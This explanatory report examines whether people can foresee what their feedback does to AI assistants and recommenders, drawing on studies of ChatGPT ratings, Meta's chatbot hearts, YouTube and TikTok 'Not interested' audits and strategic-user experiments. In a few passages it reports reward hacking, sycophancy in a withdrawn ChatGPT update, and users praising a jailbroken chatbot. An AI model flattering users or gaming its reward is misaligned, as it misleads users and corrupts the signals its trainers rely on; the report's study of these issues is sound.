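# Should people be able to predict what their feedback will do to an AI system?

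## What happens to feedback, and what it would mean to predict it

User feedback is information about how well an AI system is doing that comes from its users rather than from the company's own testers or paid raters. Recommenders and AI assistants both collect it on a large scale. A recommender chooses and orders items (videos, posts, products) for a person by predicting how they will respond. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers in conversation and runs on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Both kinds of system have feedback buttons and also draw on what people do without pressing them. How companies use the feedback varies a good deal, and users mostly cannot see it.

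According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when someone rates a ChatGPT answer, the company may train its models on the entire conversation, not just the rated answer, even if the person has opted out of training. OpenAI also tests new models on a small group of users and considers their totals of thumbs up and thumbs down when deciding whether to launch, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a rating and removes the link to the user's identity before using it.

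YouTube lists "Not interested" among the main signals behind its recommendations, but describes its effect loosely, saying that videos marked this way "help to inform what to avoid recommending in the future". The system also uses watch history, searches, likes and survey answers, and by YouTube's count it learns from over 80 billion signals. It compares each person's viewing with that of people with similar habits, so it is unclear whether one viewer's "Not interested" affects what strangers see. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* makes an even weaker claim, that the feedback "may be used" to tune recommendations, though a person can delete it later.

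### Explicit and implicit feedback

Both taps are explicit feedback, which a person gives on purpose to express a judgement. A system infers implicit feedback from behaviour, such as watch time, a regenerated answer or a deleted edit. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which explicit feedback is clear but scarce and implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. Someone may click by accident or buy an item as a gift, and a person who never opened an item may never have seen it.

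The scarcity is severe. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can leave on a chatbot's message by pressing and holding it. About one message in a thousand got one. (They call the heart an implicit signal. By the definition above it is explicit, since nobody presses and holds a message without meaning to.)

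Ordinary conversation contains far more feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) checked each turn of 109 chatbot conversations for places where the user praised the answer, rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for something missing. Among people using a chatbot for daily tasks, 30 of 34 second turns contained such feedback, as did 85 of 86 turns from the fifth onward. Very little of it was praise. The feedback was also poor training material. Some of the praise came from users who had persuaded the model to break its safety rules and were encouraging it to continue. Training on answers rewritten to address users' complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

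A deliberate dislike can mislead too. *CoNRec* (2026) proposes a way for recommenders to predict what people will dislike. In the data behind it, a user's next disliked item matched that user's main dislike only 7% of the time.

Some users give implicit feedback on purpose, which blurs the line between implicit and explicit feedback. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 people who use Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Twenty-one had marked posts "Not interested", and 20 had deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them, expecting the platform to treat this as a lack of interest. A person who changes their behaviour to shape what a system learns is a strategic user. The platform records a swipe whether the user meant it as feedback or was just bored, and has to infer which.

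### Four routes

Feedback can take any of four routes, and one tap can take several of them at once.

The shortest-lived effect of feedback is a change to the current result. For example, a post disappears from the screen when the user marks it, or a chatbot redraws a chart after the user asks for a label on the axis. Such feedback need not affect later sessions.

Feedback can also enter a personal profile, which is the information a system stores or infers about one person and uses only for that person's results. *CoNRec* reports that current recommenders typically filter out a disliked item permanently. Assistants have a counterpart called memory, which is text or summaries that an assistant keeps about a person and adds to later conversations. If someone asks an assistant to remember a nut allergy, it can add that note to a conversation about recipes months later.

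Feedback can also become training data for the shared model, which serves all users, so a change to it reaches everyone. The person who gave the feedback may gain little from this. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by the Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, considers a recommender that shows someone an unlikely item to see how they respond. The paper points out that the response may be valuable largely because it improves estimates of what other people like.

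The last route leads to staff, who receive feedback as a metric or a report. Companies track the rate of dislikes to measure satisfaction and to compare versions of a product in A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users. Complaints about illegal content sometimes have a separate form. On this route, the system changes only if someone decides to change it, and the person who complained has little chance of tracing a change to their complaint.

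Users can rarely tell which route their feedback will take. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a project with the shopping site eBay, examined 40 products with generative AI features as they stood in early 2025. Thirty-two of them asked for feedback. Most gave no indication of what would happen to it, including whether it would be used to retrain the model for everyone or adjust results for one person. When a form had a disclaimer, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and some products had already sent the vote by then.

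### How a recommender ranks and how a language model learns from preferences

A large recommender first cuts an enormous stock of items down to a shortlist and then scores what is left. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, give the standard form of the score for a user *u* and an item *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*u*, *i*) + …

Each *f* is typically a predicted reaction, such as the probability that this user will like the item or comment on it. Each *w* is the weight the platform gives that reaction, usually chosen through A/B tests. One person's feedback therefore mainly changes the predictions and leaves the weights as they are. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a comment weight 10, and the system predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. The score is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. If pressing "Not interested" halves the predicted chance of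 a like but doesn't change the other prediction, the score falls only to 0.45, and the item may stay near the top.

A language model learns first from text in general and then from examples of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a reward signal (a number for how good it was), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot score every answer by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements and use it to score the answers. The judgements usually come from paid annotators who pick the better of two answers, but they can also come from users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart from users, and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. The version trained with the most weight on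 hearts received 28% more of them from real users. But pushing too hard on this reward could produce a model that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its trainers did not want. A related fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for sycophancy in April 2025, after adding a reward signal based on thumbs ratings.

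### Five questions about an effect

A person may be able to predict one thing about feedback and be quite wrong about another. Predictability here comes down to five questions.

1. Which way does the feedback push? Even this can be unclear. People who tested feedback forms for Frik and colleagues disagreed about whether a thumb judged the answer on the screen or the whole feature.

2. How strongly? Two of the people whom Li and colleagues interviewed had to mark post after post before similar ones thinned out. One of them suspected the platform of testing whether she would notice a small reduction first.

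3. For whom? Another interviewee avoided "Not interested" because she thought that, if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it. She was treating a button that might touch only her own profile as a vote.

4. For how long? A filter can be permanent, while a request for a film to watch tonight can lapse by morning. Effects can also outlast the wish behind them: one fan who had moved on to a new anime series kept getting merchandise for the old one.

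5. Can it be undone? YouTube lets people delete their "Not interested" feedback. The form that Frik and colleagues tested had an "Unsend" link that stayed up for six seconds, and many testers missed it. OpenAI's opt-out from training covers new conversations only. Deleting a stored signal is in any case a smaller thing than removing what a shared model has already learned from it.

Feedback is legible when a person can foresee its effect well enough to choose whether and how to give it. This doesn't require exact answers to all five questions, and what a person needs to know depends on their purpose. Someone who wants fewer gambling videos needs to know whether their feedback will reduce them and roughly how long the effect will last. Someone rating an answer about an illness may care more about whether the rating will change what other patients read.

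Knowing the process is also different from foreseeing the outcome. An engineer can recite the scoring formula above and still not know what tomorrow's feed will contain, because that depends on what other people post and on thousands of predictions. Conversely, a user who has never heard of weights can learn by trial that a few quick swipes clear football from the feed. OpenAI's staff knew their own training process in April 2025 and still launched the update they had to withdraw. "We can't predict every issue," OpenAI wrote afterwards. A rule that makes companies explain the process could therefore leave people no better at foreseeing outcomes.

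One person's feedback also has a different effect from the feedback of millions together. Meta's reward model learned from a million examples, of which about 100,000 carried a heart. The effect of a single heart was almost certainly too small to detect. Together, the hearts made the chatbot's tone more positive and bubbly, which users weren't asking for when they tapped a heart on, say, a birthday poem. In a personal profile, by contrast, one press can remove an item for good. For a shared model, then, the useful prediction is what happens if a great many people reward the same thing, which no user can observe alone.

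Even when a company doesn't explain what happens to feedback, people act on folk theories, their own informal accounts of how an algorithm works. On OpenAI's user forum, one reply in the thread *What's the purpose of thumbs up/down feedback?* dismisses the buttons as a "feel good" feature with no direct part in training. A reply in another thread, *How does the Feedback really work?*, says ratings are used to train future models and perhaps, quietly, current ones. OpenAI's own account is closer to the second. People who think the buttons play no direct part in training have little reason to press them at all, while those who think their ratings train models have reason to rate carefully.

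### The claims on each side

The case for predictable feedback rests on four testable claims. The first is about autonomy, because people cannot use feedback to steer the systems that choose what they see unless they can foresee what it will change. The second is about consent, which means little if people learn only after giving feedback that it sent a whole conversation for training. The third is that predictability should produce better signals, because giving feedback takes effort and, as Boutilier and colleagues observe, users have to believe that the information they give is worthwhile. The fourth is that predictability should help accountability, since outsiders can hold a company to an effect only if they know what the effect was supposed to be.

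Two terms from law and policy are useful for discussing accountability. A system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge its outputs and get a response that can change them. Meaningful human oversight is oversight by people who understand a system well enough, and have enough power over it, to change what it does. Pressing thumbs-down resembles a small act of both, but only slightly if it has no effect or if the person has no idea what effect it will have.

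There are four arguments against a duty to make the effects of feedback predictable. First, the better people know what moves a system, the more easily sellers, creators and campaigners can game it. Second, explanations are a burden on users. In a study by Frik and colleagues, some of the testers who found a privacy notice clear admitted that they would be unlikely to read it in real life. Third, it may be technically impossible to predict how feedback will affect a model that learns from millions of ratings, and a company cannot honestly promise users an effect that its own engineers cannot foresee. Fourth, people may get good results without understanding how the system works. One user interviewed by Li and colleagues just swiped past anything they disliked, and was satisfied that the platform learned from it.

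## YouTube's "dislike" and "not interested" buttons

YouTube has long given viewers several ways to give negative feedback on a video. A thumbs-down "Dislike" button appears by the video while it plays. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" are in a three-dot menu next to each recommendation, and viewers can also delete videos from their watch history. YouTube describes the effects of "Dislike" and "Not interested" equally vaguely, so a viewer who reads the help page can't tell which is stronger, or whether either applies to one video, its channel or its whole subject. Two research teams measured the effects in 2022 and got very different results.

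### Mozilla's experiment with volunteers

*Does This Button Work?* (2022) is a study by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension and were randomly assigned to six groups. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button on every YouTube video and recommendation. In four of them, the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group: a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth, a control group, the button sent nothing, which Mozilla compared to the placebo in a medical trial. The sixth group saw no extra button.

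The placebo matters because recommendations change even without feedback. Someone who rejects a video attacking vaccines and then sees fewer such videos can't know whether the rejection was the cause. The people who pressed a button that did nothing show how recommendations would have changed without the feedback.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 volunteers who received about 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of them used the button, and they rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each.

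To decide which later recommendations were unwanted, Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards, and called a pair bad if the two were too similar. Twenty-four research assistants at the University of Exeter judged 44,434 pairs. Their instructions covered several kinds of similarity, such as the same subject or the same political opinion. Mozilla admitted that it couldn't define "similar" precisely, since two videos about different games may look alike to someone who has no interest in games and quite different to a fan. In one bad pair, someone rejected a list of scary film endings, and YouTube later recommended the same channel's list of scary opening scenes. In another, someone rejected live webcams from wartime Ukraine, and YouTube later recommended a different channel's video about dead Russian soldiers.

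Mozilla also trained a language model on these judgements and used it to estimate the similarity of 163 million pairs. The model wasn't accurate enough to detect small differences between groups, so the comparison of buttons is based on the pairs that people judged.

Lodewick (2022) reported in *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want* that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, a dislike 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Bad recommendations were already fairly rare without feedback. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, about 2.3% of the control group's later recommendations were too similar to a given rejected video. At that rate, 1,000 recommendations would include 23 similar videos with no feedback, about 20 after "Not interested", a drop few people would notice, and about 13 after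 "Don't recommend channel".

"Don't recommend channel" has the clearest label, so Mozilla could check whether the button does what its label implies. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected video's channel, compared with 0.1% in the group whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". So most of the channel's videos stopped being recommended, but some still appeared, even within a week. A few of these volunteers may have gone back to the channel through search, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

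Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* also reports a survey of 2,757 volunteers. Among those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations hadn't changed at all, 27.6% felt that they had, and 23.0% gave a mixed account. The sample isn't representative, because the volunteers had chosen to install an extension called RegretsReporter and many presumably had complaints.

One respondent who gave a mixed answer had been trying to get rid of music theory videos, which fell from half of the home page to "maybe like 1/6th". That two-thirds reduction is larger than any control achieved in Mozilla's experiment. The respondent was still dissatisfied because YouTube seemed to have lowered the interest's priority without removing it.

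YouTube objected to how Mozilla defined failure. In The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said that viewers can ask to avoid a particular video or channel, but not a whole topic or speaker, and that Mozilla's definition of "similar" ignored this. She said that filtering out entire topics or viewpoints could create echo chambers. She also said that Mozilla's sample was unrepresentative and that YouTube's own surveys show that viewers are generally satisfied.

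This objection is partly reasonable. If "Not interested" means only "not this video", recommending a second video on the same subject is not a failure, and the 11% measures something YouTube never promised. But YouTube doesn't explain this limit on the button or the help page, so viewers would have had to learn it from a spokeswoman's reply to a critical report.

### Scripted accounts at the University of Michigan

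Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used accounts run by computer scripts, known as sock puppets, instead of volunteers. They ran 140 accounts in August 2022, and 139 finished. Each account watched 40 videos, for up to half an hour each, on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheists who criticise religion), the American political left and the American political right. This filled part of the account's homepage with videos on that topic, which the researchers called a stain. The account then tried to scrub the stain by repeating one strategy 40 times. A control group only refreshed the homepage.

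The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and in the sidebar beside a playing video. They did this before the viewing, after it and after the scrubbing. They decided whether a recommendation was on topic by classifying its channel.

As intended, the viewing phase raised the topics' share of homepage recommendations, from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. Pressing "Not interested" then cut their share by an average of 88%. Antitheist videos fell from 42% of the homepage to 2%, right-wing videos from 26% to 2%, and alt-right videos from 18% to none. Left-wing videos had the smallest proportional drop, from 28% to 10%.

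Deleting videos from the watch history cut recommendations on the topic by 77% on average. Clicking "Don't recommend channel" cut them by 49%, disliking videos the account had already watched by 45%, and disliking newly recommended videos by 30%.

"Not interested" also reduced videos from channels that the account had never rejected, so YouTube's system had treated the presses as evidence about the topic. "Don't recommend channel" matched its label much more closely. The rejected channels almost disappeared, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16% to 24% of the homepage.

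The homepage effects did not carry over to the sidebar, where no strategy made a statistically significant difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that the video being watched influences the sidebar more than anything the viewer did earlier. Someone who opens an antitheist video can expect to see more of them beside it, even if they have rejected many on the homepage.

Each percentage is based on only 50 recommendations, because five accounts tried each strategy on each topic and each had ten homepage recommendations. A single video therefore changes a result by two percentage points. The homepage can also change without any feedback. Among the control accounts for the political left, the topic's share rose from 20% to 34% while the accounts only refreshed the page.

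### How two audits of the same buttons can disagree

The audits took place within months of each other, but they put "Not interested" at opposite ends of the ranking. The last column below comes from a survey that Liu and colleagues ran alongside their audit. American adults who had used a control against unwanted recommendations rated how effective it was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

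| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average cut in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users' rating, 1 to 5 (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% (watched videos), 30% (recommended videos) | 2.52 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |

Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Mozilla's assistants judged whether a new video was too similar to a specific video the person had rejected, while the Michigan team checked whether it came from a channel that belonged to a broad topic. Mozilla also pooled recommendations from the homepage and the sidebar, while the 88% figure covers only the homepage. Both audits found that feedback had more effect on the homepage than in the sidebar.

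Auditors can correctly report different effects for the "Not interested" button, depending on what they count. Suppose that in one week YouTube recommends 30 diet videos to a viewer on the homepage and 90 in the sidebar. The viewer marks each one on the homepage "Not interested", and the following week there are 6 on the homepage and still 90 in the sidebar. An auditor who counts only the homepage reports that the button removed 80% of the unwanted videos. An auditor who counts both reports 20%, because the total fell from 120 to 96. A third auditor, who checks only for the channel of the first rejected video, can report complete success if that channel never appears again.

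Liu and colleagues' scripted accounts also did nothing but scrub during the scrubbing phase, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as they liked and may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected. Even volunteers in the control group could press YouTube's own buttons, which would have made the groups more alike and the effects look smaller. Liu and colleagues raise both possibilities.

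Persistence is probably just as important. Mozilla's volunteers each rejected about five videos over as long as seven months, while a scripted account had 40 attempts in a few hours. This could also explain why the ranking changed. One press of "Don't recommend channel" can remove a whole channel, whereas "Not interested" gives a weak hint about a subject, and the system may need dozens of these hints before it acts. Neither team varied the number of presses, so this remains a guess.

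The order of the users' ratings is much closer to Mozilla's than to that of the scripted accounts, as one would expect if most people press a button a few times and then judge by what they see. Mozilla's figures are the better guide to what an occasional press will do, while the Michigan figures show what a very determined person could achieve on the homepage.

### TikTok's button in 2026

Both YouTube audits are now four years old, and a company can change its recommender at any time. The most careful recent test is of TikTok, where "Not interested" appears when a viewer presses and holds a video or opens the share menu. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) cloned an account by copying its viewing history to several new ones. The clones then behaved differently, which let the researchers compare what happened to accounts with the same past.

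In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped every video, and 4.75% for clones that marked cooking videos "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account that had never shown an interest in cooking. Pressing the button cut cooking videos by 84% compared with continuing to watch them, close to the Michigan result for YouTube's homepage. The button had this effect even though these clones watched each cooking video before rejecting it, and watching normally counts in a video's favour.

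The researchers then ran the comparison 15 times, five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" beat skipping in ten runs, and the other five showed no significant difference. The scripts followed the same rules every time, so a real user who finds the button no better than skipping may simply have had a run like those five.

In the last phase, some cloned accounts went back to watching the topic. Researchers counted a relapse if such an account then received significantly more of it than an account that kept rejecting it. Of the 15 accounts that had only skipped videos, 11 relapsed, compared with 5 of the 15 that had pressed "Not interested". The button's effect therefore lasted longer than that of skipping, but new viewing could override it.

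Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reported that rejected topics may begin to return within minutes after a person stops pressing the button, but the accounts had also started watching the videos again. It isn't obvious what a recommender should do in that case. Someone who has become interested in cooking again would want the recipes back, while someone trying to give up gambling might want their earlier rejection to outweigh what they watched tonight. The system can't distinguish these two people from watch time alone. TikTok hadn't replied to the outlet's questions when the article appeared.

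Scripted accounts also have weaknesses. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that its scripted accounts liked videos and followed people on TikTok's website, but most of these actions were missing when the researchers checked the accounts afterwards. Researchers could therefore conclude that a button has no effect when the platform never registered the press. Actions taken in the mobile app did appear, and Kaplan and colleagues used the app. But their accounts simulated interest in one topic at a time and never liked, shared or followed anything. Kaplan and colleagues don't dismiss users who say that the button didn't work, since a statistically significant change can still be much smaller than a person expected.

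### What people believe the buttons do

Many YouTube users don't know that some of these buttons exist. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, which started with 300 people and weighted the answers to represent adult YouTube users in the United States, 94% knew about "Dislike", 56% about "Not interested" and 35% about "Don't recommend channel". But among people who had received unwanted recommendations and knew the button in question, 83% had used "Not interested" to get rid of them, compared with 38% for "Dislike".

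Children seem to favour the more familiar "dislike" button. In a 2025 experiment by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, 29% of the children disliked at least one post in a feed and 5% marked one "Not interested".

Convenience affects how much feedback people give. Rejecting a recommendation through YouTube's own menus took at least two clicks, while a button added by Mozilla's extension took one. Volunteers with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. A few very heavy users made that comparison unreliable, but the difference was clear when they were excluded, at 50 compared with 23. An earlier review by the design group Superbloom had described YouTube's controls as a maze of loops and dead ends.

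People who do find a button can expect different things from it. In interviews for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), one person said that after pressing "Not interested" on YouTube "they usually take the video away", which is the narrow view of feedback that YouTube's spokeswoman later gave. A Facebook user who had dismissed a recommendation as irrelevant expected to receive no more like it, which is the broad view that Mozilla tested. Most of the people interviewed did nothing about recommendations they didn't want.

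A decade ago, researchers were still asking whether people knew that an algorithm chose their posts. Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020) review that work in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*. In a 2015 study of Facebook by Eslami and others, only 37.5% of participants knew that the site filtered their News Feed. Some of the rest had noticed that posts by friends and relatives were missing, and believed that those people had chosen to hide them. Rader and Gray, who catalogued beliefs about the same feed, also found people who thought that their friends decided who saw what. People who believe this have little reason to press a feedback button, because the remedy would be to talk to the friend.

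Later researchers took awareness more for granted and asked where folk theories come from. DeVito and others compared several social media platforms and found that people build their theories from more than one source. Siles and others found two main theories among users of the music service Spotify: that it is a sort of social being that makes recommendations by keeping people under surveillance, and that it is a machine its users train.

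People can know that an algorithm exists without knowing what a button does to it. *I Really Don't Know What "Thumbs Up" Means*, a 2019 paper on film recommenders by Alvarado and others, proposed that designers make people aware of the algorithm, let them see and manage the profile it holds on them, and give them more control.

For the 2020 study, Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 YouTube viewers aged between 37 and 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany. The participants were well educated but had no training in computing, and none of them made videos. They were comparatively aware of the recommender but had a limited understanding of it. They explained its recommendations in terms of the viewer, other users, the algorithm and the company. All four do have an influence, but it is hard to judge how much each contributes. Someone who thinks company policy determines most of what they see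 will expect little from a button, while someone who thinks their own actions determine it will blame themselves when unwanted videos come back. Mozilla heard from people who blamed themselves for ruining their recommendations by accidentally clicking on one sensational video.

A sample of 18 is too small to show how common any of these beliefs are, and the study predates much of the public argument about feeds. By 2025, the users of Chinese platforms whom Li and colleagues interviewed treated even a swipe as a deliberate message.

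YouTube has begun to remove one of the choices that confused people. Tubefilter's *YouTube hid the dislike button. Now it's considering a name change* (2025) reported a test on Shorts, YouTube's short videos, that merged "Dislike" and "Not interested" into one option in a pop-up menu, with some people seeing the first label and others the second. YouTube's reason, according to Attack of the Fanboy, was that users treat the two buttons the same way. YouTube has since announced an update that retires the dislike button on Shorts and features a "Not Interested" button for shaping the feed.

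The survey by Liu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that explanation, at least for YouTube as a whole, since people were more than twice as likely to have used "Not interested" against unwanted recommendations. The two labels can also express different judgements. A keen cyclist may dislike a bad video about cycling and still want more videos about cycling. Having one button fewer leaves users with less to misunderstand, but it takes away a way for that cyclist to make the distinction.

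### Why trial and error doesn't settle it

Without an explanation, people experiment. Among Mozilla's survey respondents, 224 mentioned avoiding or ignoring certain videos, 184 used the search bar to steer their recommendations, and 73 had created a separate account just to watch certain videos. One person used to log out of YouTube to watch Super Bowl commercials, sometimes on another device, to keep them from affecting later recommendations.

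Trying a control and watching what happens is a sensible way to learn about most machines. Alvarado and colleagues cite the design theorist Donald Norman, who argued that people's mental models of a system are never technically accurate, and that people keep adjusting them through use until they work. People learn what a light switch does in one or two tries because the light responds at once and nothing else in the room changes. A feed changes constantly even when no one presses a button, so it is harder to tell what a press did.

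Viewers can easily be misled if they judge a button by comparing one page of recommendations with the next. Suppose that a viewer's homepage shows ten recommendations, each with a 30% chance of being about gambling, independently of the others. The viewer sees three gambling videos, presses a button once and counts again on the next page. If the button does nothing, the next page will still have fewer than three gambling videos 38% of the time, so more than a third of the people who try this will wrongly conclude that the button works. If the button cuts gambling videos by 11%, the next page will have three or more 52% of the time, and about half of the people who try it will wrongly conclude that the button does nothing.

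A viewer could discover by experiment what "Not interested" does if its effect is as large as the Michigan team measured, but not if it is as small as Mozilla measured. To have an 80% chance of telling Mozilla's 11% cut from no cut, by the usual statistical standard, the viewer would have to count gambling videos in nearly 3,000 recommendations before pressing the button and nearly 3,000 after. For the Michigan team's 88% cut, about 30 before and 30 after would be enough.

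Actual feeds are harder to interpret than this because recommendations change even when nobody presses a button. Mozilla found that recommendations similar to a rejected video became rarer over the following weeks even in the control group, perhaps because YouTube assumes that interests fade. Anyone who presses a button and checks a month later is therefore likely to see an improvement and credit the button. A news event or a new trend can also make similar videos more common, so a press that helped appears to have done nothing. A single viewer can't separate the button's effect from these other changes. Mozilla needed thousands of volunteers and a placebo button to do so.

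The theories people form this way still affect what they do. Several of Mozilla's respondents had stopped watching videos they wanted to see, for fear of what YouTube would recommend next. One avoided an interesting-looking video because it might bring politically extreme recommendations. Another felt "punished" for trying to change the algorithm's behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite a usability study in which viewers shied away from using the buttons because they were unsure how doing so would affect their recommendations and settings. Some of the effects also looked irreversible to viewers.

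Some newer tools let people state a rule instead of hinting at what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes software for the social network Bluesky that lets users build their own feeds from topics, keywords and authors. Tens of thousands of these feeds are now available for others to adopt. If someone excludes a keyword and a post containing it appears anyway, that one post is enough to show them that the rule has failed.

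## Experiments on people who are told how their feedback is used

YouTube viewers have to guess what "Not interested" does and have no good way to check. In an experiment, researchers can explain how a system uses feedback and then test whether the explanation improves the feedback people give, the results they get, or only how they feel about the system.

### One sentence about likes

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip or restart a song. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random from bestsellers in 16 genres, so the buttons people pressed didn't affect which songs it picked. Any differences between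 groups therefore came from the instructions.

In the first session, the researchers told everyone to use the player as they would use Spotify. Before the second, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long people listened to each song. They gave a third group no new information. People told about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for people told about listening time. The third group's average was in between.

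Listening time changed much less. People who wanted to signal their taste this way would listen longer to songs they liked and drop the others sooner, which would widen the spread of listening times without necessarily changing the average. The average didn't change significantly. The spread grew somewhat in the group that had heard about listening time, but the increase wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. This may be because a like takes no effort, while sending a signal through listening time means sitting through a song or cutting it short.

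These listeners may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but a second comparison makes that less likely. At the start, half of the participants learned that they would get personal recommendations at the end, while the other half learned that the study was about the tastes of the general public. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song, although nobody had suggested any of this. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the system their taste, as a strategic user would, or they may have been more motivated because they had something to gain.

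Listeners over and under 35 both rated more songs when they expected recommendations, though the younger ones relied more on quick skips. The expectation led frequent users of music platforms to rate 4.7 more songs and infrequent users to rate 1.5 more.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. About 47% clearly described doing so on the platforms they normally use, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions and its count of people who did so varied a lot between sessions. One participant hated a Blink-182 song that came up in the experiment but gave it a like, hoping to hear more punk. Another sometimes enjoys a song but doesn't press thumbs-up, to avoid a feed full of the same artist. A system that treats feedback as a direct measure of taste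 would overestimate how much the first participant enjoyed the song and underestimate how much the second did.

The experiment is good evidence that people give different feedback when they are told how it is used, but not that the feedback becomes more useful. Cen and colleagues didn't measure whether people who tried to steer the system ended up with music they liked more. The songs also stayed random, so people were responding to a description of the algorithm rather than to its effects. A platform that gave a false description would presumably get much the same response, at least until users noticed.

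### The horror fan who avoids comedies

Steering a recommender can help both the user and the platform, but it can cause problems when the platform later wants to change something. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) explains why by modelling the user and the platform as players in a repeated game. The platform first declares how it will choose recommendations. In each round it recommends something, the user responds, and the platform updates its estimate of what the user is like. A naive user gives whichever response is best for them at that moment, while a strategic user considers what the platform will learn from each response and chooses the pattern of responses that is best for them in the long run.

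In the paper's main example, a platform recommends films and the user either clicks or doesn't. For a film *Z*, let *B* be 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not, and let *a*(*Z*) be 1 if the user likes the film and −1 if not. The payoffs are:

user's payoff = *B* × *a*(*Z*)

platform's payoff = *B*

Both gain when the user clicks on a film they like. Only the platform gains when the user clicks on one they dislike.

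The platform has just three models of a user: someone who clicks only on horror, someone who clicks only on comedies, and someone who clicks on anything. Suppose a horror fan also enjoys some comedies and clicks on everything she likes. Her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only model, under which such a click is impossible. The platform then treats her as someone who clicks on anything and fills half of her feed with comedies, most of which she dislikes.

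Suppose the platform has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and she likes 80 of the horror films and 20 of the comedies. If she clicks honestly, her feed is half horror and half comedy, and she likes 50 of every 100 recommendations. If she never clicks on a comedy, the platform settles on the horror-only model, and she likes 80 of every 100, losing only the 20 comedies she would have enjoyed. (This ignores the few random recommendations that the platform makes to keep learning.) The platform gains too, because its clicks rise from 50 to 80. This happens because its three models describe her so badly that it chooses a worse feed when she clicks honestly than when she hides her liking for some comedies.

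This result depends on the platform and the user having similar interests. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour never hurts the platform when its payoff is identical to the user's, or when the payoffs are related as they are here. Their proof doesn't cover a platform that earns most from content the user would rather not see.

The trouble comes when the platform considers a change, such as showing fewer films flagged as toxic. Suppose the filter would remove most of the gory horror she enjoys, along with most of the crude comedies she can't stand. She would like five in six of the remaining comedies. She would then do best to click only on comedies, and she would like (and click on) 83 of every 100 recommendations, up from 80. But the platform's records show no clicks on comedies from her, so it predicts that the filter will reduce her clicks. It may therefore drop a change that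 would have been good for both of them.

The paper proves that the platform's prediction can be badly wrong even if its models can describe almost any behaviour and the new algorithm is very close to the old one. The data accurately record what a strategic user did under the old algorithm, but she would behave differently under the new one. If users are naive, a platform with sufficiently detailed models can predict the effects of a change as precisely as it likes.

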